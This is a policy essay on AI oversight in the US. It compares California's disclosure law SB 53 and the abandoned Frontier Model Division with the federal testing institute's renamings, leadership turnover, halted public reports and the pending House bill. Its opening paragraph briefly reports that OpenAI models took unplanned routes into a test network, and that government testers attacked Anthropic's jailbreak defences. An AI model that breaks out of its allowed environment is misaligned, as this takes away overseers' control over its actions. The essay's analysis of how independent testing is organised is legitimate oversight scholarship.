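Other weaknesses don't appear in any document because the developer doesn't know about them. Nobody reading the plans for the "Zero Energy" test network could have found the unplanned routes that OpenAI's models took into it. Anthropic strengthened its defences against jailbreaks after American and British testers attacked them. A state official reading Anthropic's account of those defences would have seen only the weaknesses the company already knew about.

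SB 53 is weak evidence against skilled review of developers' documents, though, because it provides for very little of it. Nobody has tried the kind of review planned for the Frontier Model Division. California instead relied on publication, and required officials to review incidents but not tests.

People inside a company can reveal what its reports leave out, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation. But its special protections cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies, including by removing contractors. An outside tester who discovered that a company had misreported a result might know that result better than anyone, but would have no protection under these provisions.

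### Whether disclosure and liability make developers test

Supporters of disclosure can answer that the state doesn't have to find a model's weaknesses if it gives developers a reason to look for them. A company that must publish test results has to produce some, and competitors, journalists and researchers will notice if the results look inadequate. If the company could also lose a lawsuit after an accident, it would want evidence that it had taken care.

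This is plausible but has not been shown under SB 53. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, so their tests in 2026 can't be credited to the law. Better evidence would come from the developers whose reporting legislators considered inconsistent or insufficient, but no published study seems to show that these companies began testing more thoroughly after January 2026.

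Legislators barely tried liability. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they traded away SB 53's liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. They also cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been more than $10 million for a newly trained covered model. Injured people can still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 adds no new penalty for testing badly.

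So far the objection to paper review has better support than the reply. Government testers have found weaknesses that a developer then fixed, while nobody has publicly traced a similar discovery to SB 53's paperwork. The comparison is a little unfair to the states, since their first summaries aren't due until 2027 and discoveries in confidential reports may never become public. State offices without testers have still been useful, because they can require companies to make public promises, punish them for breaking those promises and, as the subpoena of OpenAI suggests, investigate after something has gone wrong.

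California's government no longer considers disclosure enough. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the Frontier Model Division. The agency advised the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also wanted power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Rob Reich, one of the federal institute's first leaders, was among its advisers. Newsom was responding to public alarm as well as to evidence, but his administration concluded after a year's experience of disclosure that companies should no longer set their own standards.

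Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the plan in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposed tests would be independent of the companies and, judging by the two new laws, would probably be run by private organisations. But writing baseline standards is much harder than receiving incident reports, and the state would need people who know how models are tested.

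New York has gone further by deciding to pay for testers. On 10 November, Governor Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reports that the centre will conduct "independent" tests of frontier systems and train safety experts. Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure and whether someone could manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that it will bring together more than 80 researchers and use Empire AI, the state's university computing project.

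Chip Dispatch puts the centre's funding at $55 million. That is more than five times what Congress allocated to the federal institute for 2026, though the state's money may cover several years and will also pay for research and training. The centre will presumably still have to ask developers for access to unreleased models, as the federal institute does.

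## Political control and legal footing of the federal institute

OpenAI's case for leaving frontier models to federal agencies assumed that those agencies could still test them a few years later, which was far from certain for the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department had set up the institute in November 2023 under its existing powers, largely to do work that President Biden's executive order assigned to NIST. Congress let NIST spend money on the institute but never passed a law creating it or defining its duties.

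A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a commerce secretary can reorganise an office inside the department largely at will. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed, would have given the institute firmer legal backing, but the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

### A new president and a new name

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the order gave tasks to NIST but did not create the institute. But the revocation ended the order's instruction to make companies report on large training runs, the closest the federal government had come to compulsory disclosure. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in early February, the same month as the reports of planned mass firings at NIST.

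In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST writes that he "re-established" it, and he did not need a vote in Congress. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

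The institute's work changed less than its name. CAISI kept the taskforce on national security testing that the institute had founded, and published its DeepSeek evaluation in September. It also kept the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. At the end of 2025, a defender of the federal view could fairly have said that the institute was still testing models, even though it had lost its founding order, its director and its name.

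### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then dropped him within days. Mitchell reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns was ousted four days into the job (Khanna 2026). The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

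Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". In 2024 Anthropic had complained that state officials lacked firsthand experience of developing frontier models. Burns had worked for two companies that develop them, and apparently lost the post because of one of those jobs. If so, the effect extends beyond his appointment, because very few companies offer this experience and an office that can't hire from one of them loses a good part of its candidates.

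His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and reports that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Khanna's letter, which relies on press reports, says the White House forced Fall out. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, also became acting head of CAISI. In November the office still had no permanent director, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

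### The end of public reports

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it deleted the announcement. CNN reports that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

That order, signed in June, put three other agencies in charge of setting up the classified process for testing models' cyber abilities: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that CISA can do its share, because the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA's condition weakens one possible defence of the federal view, that CAISI's troubles don't matter much if stronger agencies have taken over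 its most sensitive work. The NSA, however, is a far larger and more secure organisation than CAISI ever was.

The same month, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much the public should see. Some Republicans disliked the pause too. In a June letter copied to the NSA's director, the White House chief of staff and Lutnick, Senator Budd (2026) defended CAISI's public research and cited its DeepSeek evaluation.

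Some work still came out during the pause. In July CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and in October Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark it had built with CAISI. Both projects had an outside partner, and neither was a report on an unreleased American model. Khanna complained that CAISI had even stopped publishing findings on how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party claims, a subject Trump's action plan had assigned it to study. By November the Associated Press was reporting simply that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

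An evaluator can do good work in secret, and often must when testing for weapons risks. But outsiders then can't find mistakes like the inconsistent cyber score in the 2024 report on o1. If CAISI made a similar mistake in 2026, only officials and perhaps the developer could have noticed it.

### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions an executive order requiring the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. Little can therefore be inferred about the office's work from its new name. But this was the office's second renaming in about 16 months, and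 the administration could make both changes without Congress.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a more important change, a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the office jointly with him six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the department dropped Burns.

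On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is hard to challenge because it leaves the official structure unchanged, and on paper CAISSI was still part of the Commerce Department.

Trump had asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to do this, since it already has agreements with the main developers, but by early November nobody had publicly given it the job.

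Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could now alter or bury findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make the decisions. Others thought that proximity to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Testers can be more useful when their warnings reach the person who decides than when they publish a careful report that officials ignore, and CAISSI has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

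The evidence so far favours the critics, though less strongly than they suggest. The White House is not publicly known to have changed a test result, but it has several times controlled what CAISI could tell the public, and according to at least one report it chose who could lead the office. The promised benefits are harder to find. CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year in November, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, even though OpenAI had joined those asking for more. If the office has gained influence inside the government, the evidence is probably secret, so defenders of the arrangement can't easily cite it.

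Britain's institute also started without a statute. It has continued through a change of governing party and a change of name, from "Safety" to "Security", and was still publishing detailed tests of American models in December 2026. A testing office can evidently remain stable without a statute. British ministers have wanted a well-funded office that publishes, and their support seems to have mattered more than the institute's legal form.

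### What the House bill would change

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 to write the office into law. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), lists a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, among its sponsors. According to MeriTalk, it builds on recommendations from a bipartisan task force that Obernolte helped lead in the previous Congress.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text put to the committee's vote, would require the Commerce Department to create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center would evaluate American and foreign models under voluntary agreements with developers, and could run classified tests. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This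 would give the center some of the influence that supporters of White House control want, without moving its staff.

The bill would also let the department appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. That maximum salary is well above what NIST had budgeted for its senior computer scientists. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15 experts, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

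But the bill would have prevented few of the events of 2025 and 2026.

| Event | If the House bill had already been law |
|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order | The center's duties would have stayed in force |
| Lutnick changes the name and mission | He would have needed Congress to change the legal name or duties, but could still have set priorities |
| Commerce drops Burns, and Fall leaves | Still possible, because the director would have no fixed term and no protection against removal |
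| CAISI renegotiates its agreements | Still possible |
| Officials stop the public reports | Still possible, because publication is optional |
| White House supervises senior staff | Still possible, because the bill does not forbid it |

Under the publication clause, the director "may" release an evaluation but does not have to. A director whom the commerce secretary can dismiss is unlikely to release one against the secretary's wishes. The bill requires the center's publications to follow NIST's normal internal review, as far as the director finds practicable. This might make it harder for a political official to rewrite a report, but it would not stop a report from being withheld.

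Anything a developer gives the center would be exempt from public records requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that developer. California therefore could not base enforcement on material a company had shared with federal testers, even if someone passed it on to the state. Developers would probably share more on those terms. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

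The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none and adopted amendments that add standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members left the funding level to be settled before the full House voted. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action in early August. In mid-September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The full House had apparently not voted on the bill by early December.

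Even a stronger statute might not have protected the institute from White House control. Congress created the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, and gave its 24 members staggered six-year terms, according to NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat*. In April 2026 the White House removed all of them on a single Friday and gave no reason until the following Monday, as Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reports. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat in NTD's headline, had asked California in 2024 to leave AI safety to the federal government. Obernolte's bill would give the center's director less formal protection than those board members had.

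### Would a California office have lasted longer?

The Frontier Model Division never existed, so it can only be judged as a plan. The plan had one clear legal advantage, which was that a governor could not have abolished the division by revoking an order. The Legislature would have had to pass a new law. One party controlled both houses of the Legislature and the governor's office throughout 2025 and 2026, so the division would not have faced anything like the change of president that the federal institute went through in January 2025.

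California's planned Frontier Model Division would still have been a political body. Under both the July 2024 text of the bill and the final one, the governor would have chosen a majority of the board. The division could have spent developers' fees only after legislators appropriated them, and a California governor can strike individual items from a budget. A governor who disliked the division could have cut its staff without changing the statute.

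So far, funding has mattered more than a statute for getting work done. The federal institute had no statute, but it had an allocation and tested dozens of models. CalCompute's official planning group has a statutory basis but no money.

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created by ballot initiative in 2020, is a more encouraging precedent. It has survived with a five-member board of political appointees, much like the one planned for the division. But the initiative also guaranteed the agency about $10 million a year and limited how legislators could amend the law. SB 1047 offered the division neither protection. Even with these protections, the privacy agency is not immune to pressure. Its board narrowed draft rules on automated decisions after Governor Newsom objected to them in a 2025 letter.

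Congress could also have undone much of the division's work. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a wider AI bill that would write the federal center into law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws for three years. Such a law would leave a state office in place but cancel the duties that the state places on developers, which were the source of the division's reports and fees. Three years without either might have left little of the division. A state office that tested openly available models would be safer, because it could download and run them without regulating anyone.

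The division would probably have kept its name and legal duties longer than the federal institute did, and its yearly public summaries would have been harder to stop because the bill required them. It is much less certain that the division would have kept good staff, since it would have had its own budget fights, and experts who had seen legislators delete the office once might have hesitated to join it. In fact, legislators removed the division before it opened and did not revive it in SB 53. A government can set up an office more easily by administrative decision than by statute, which helps explain why the federal institute existed.

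Washington's troubles would also have affected a California body, because the final text of SB 1047 tied the state's guidance and audit rules to the federal institute's guidance. By January 2027, when the audit rules were due, California's officials would have been trying to match the guidance of an institute that no longer published most of its findings.
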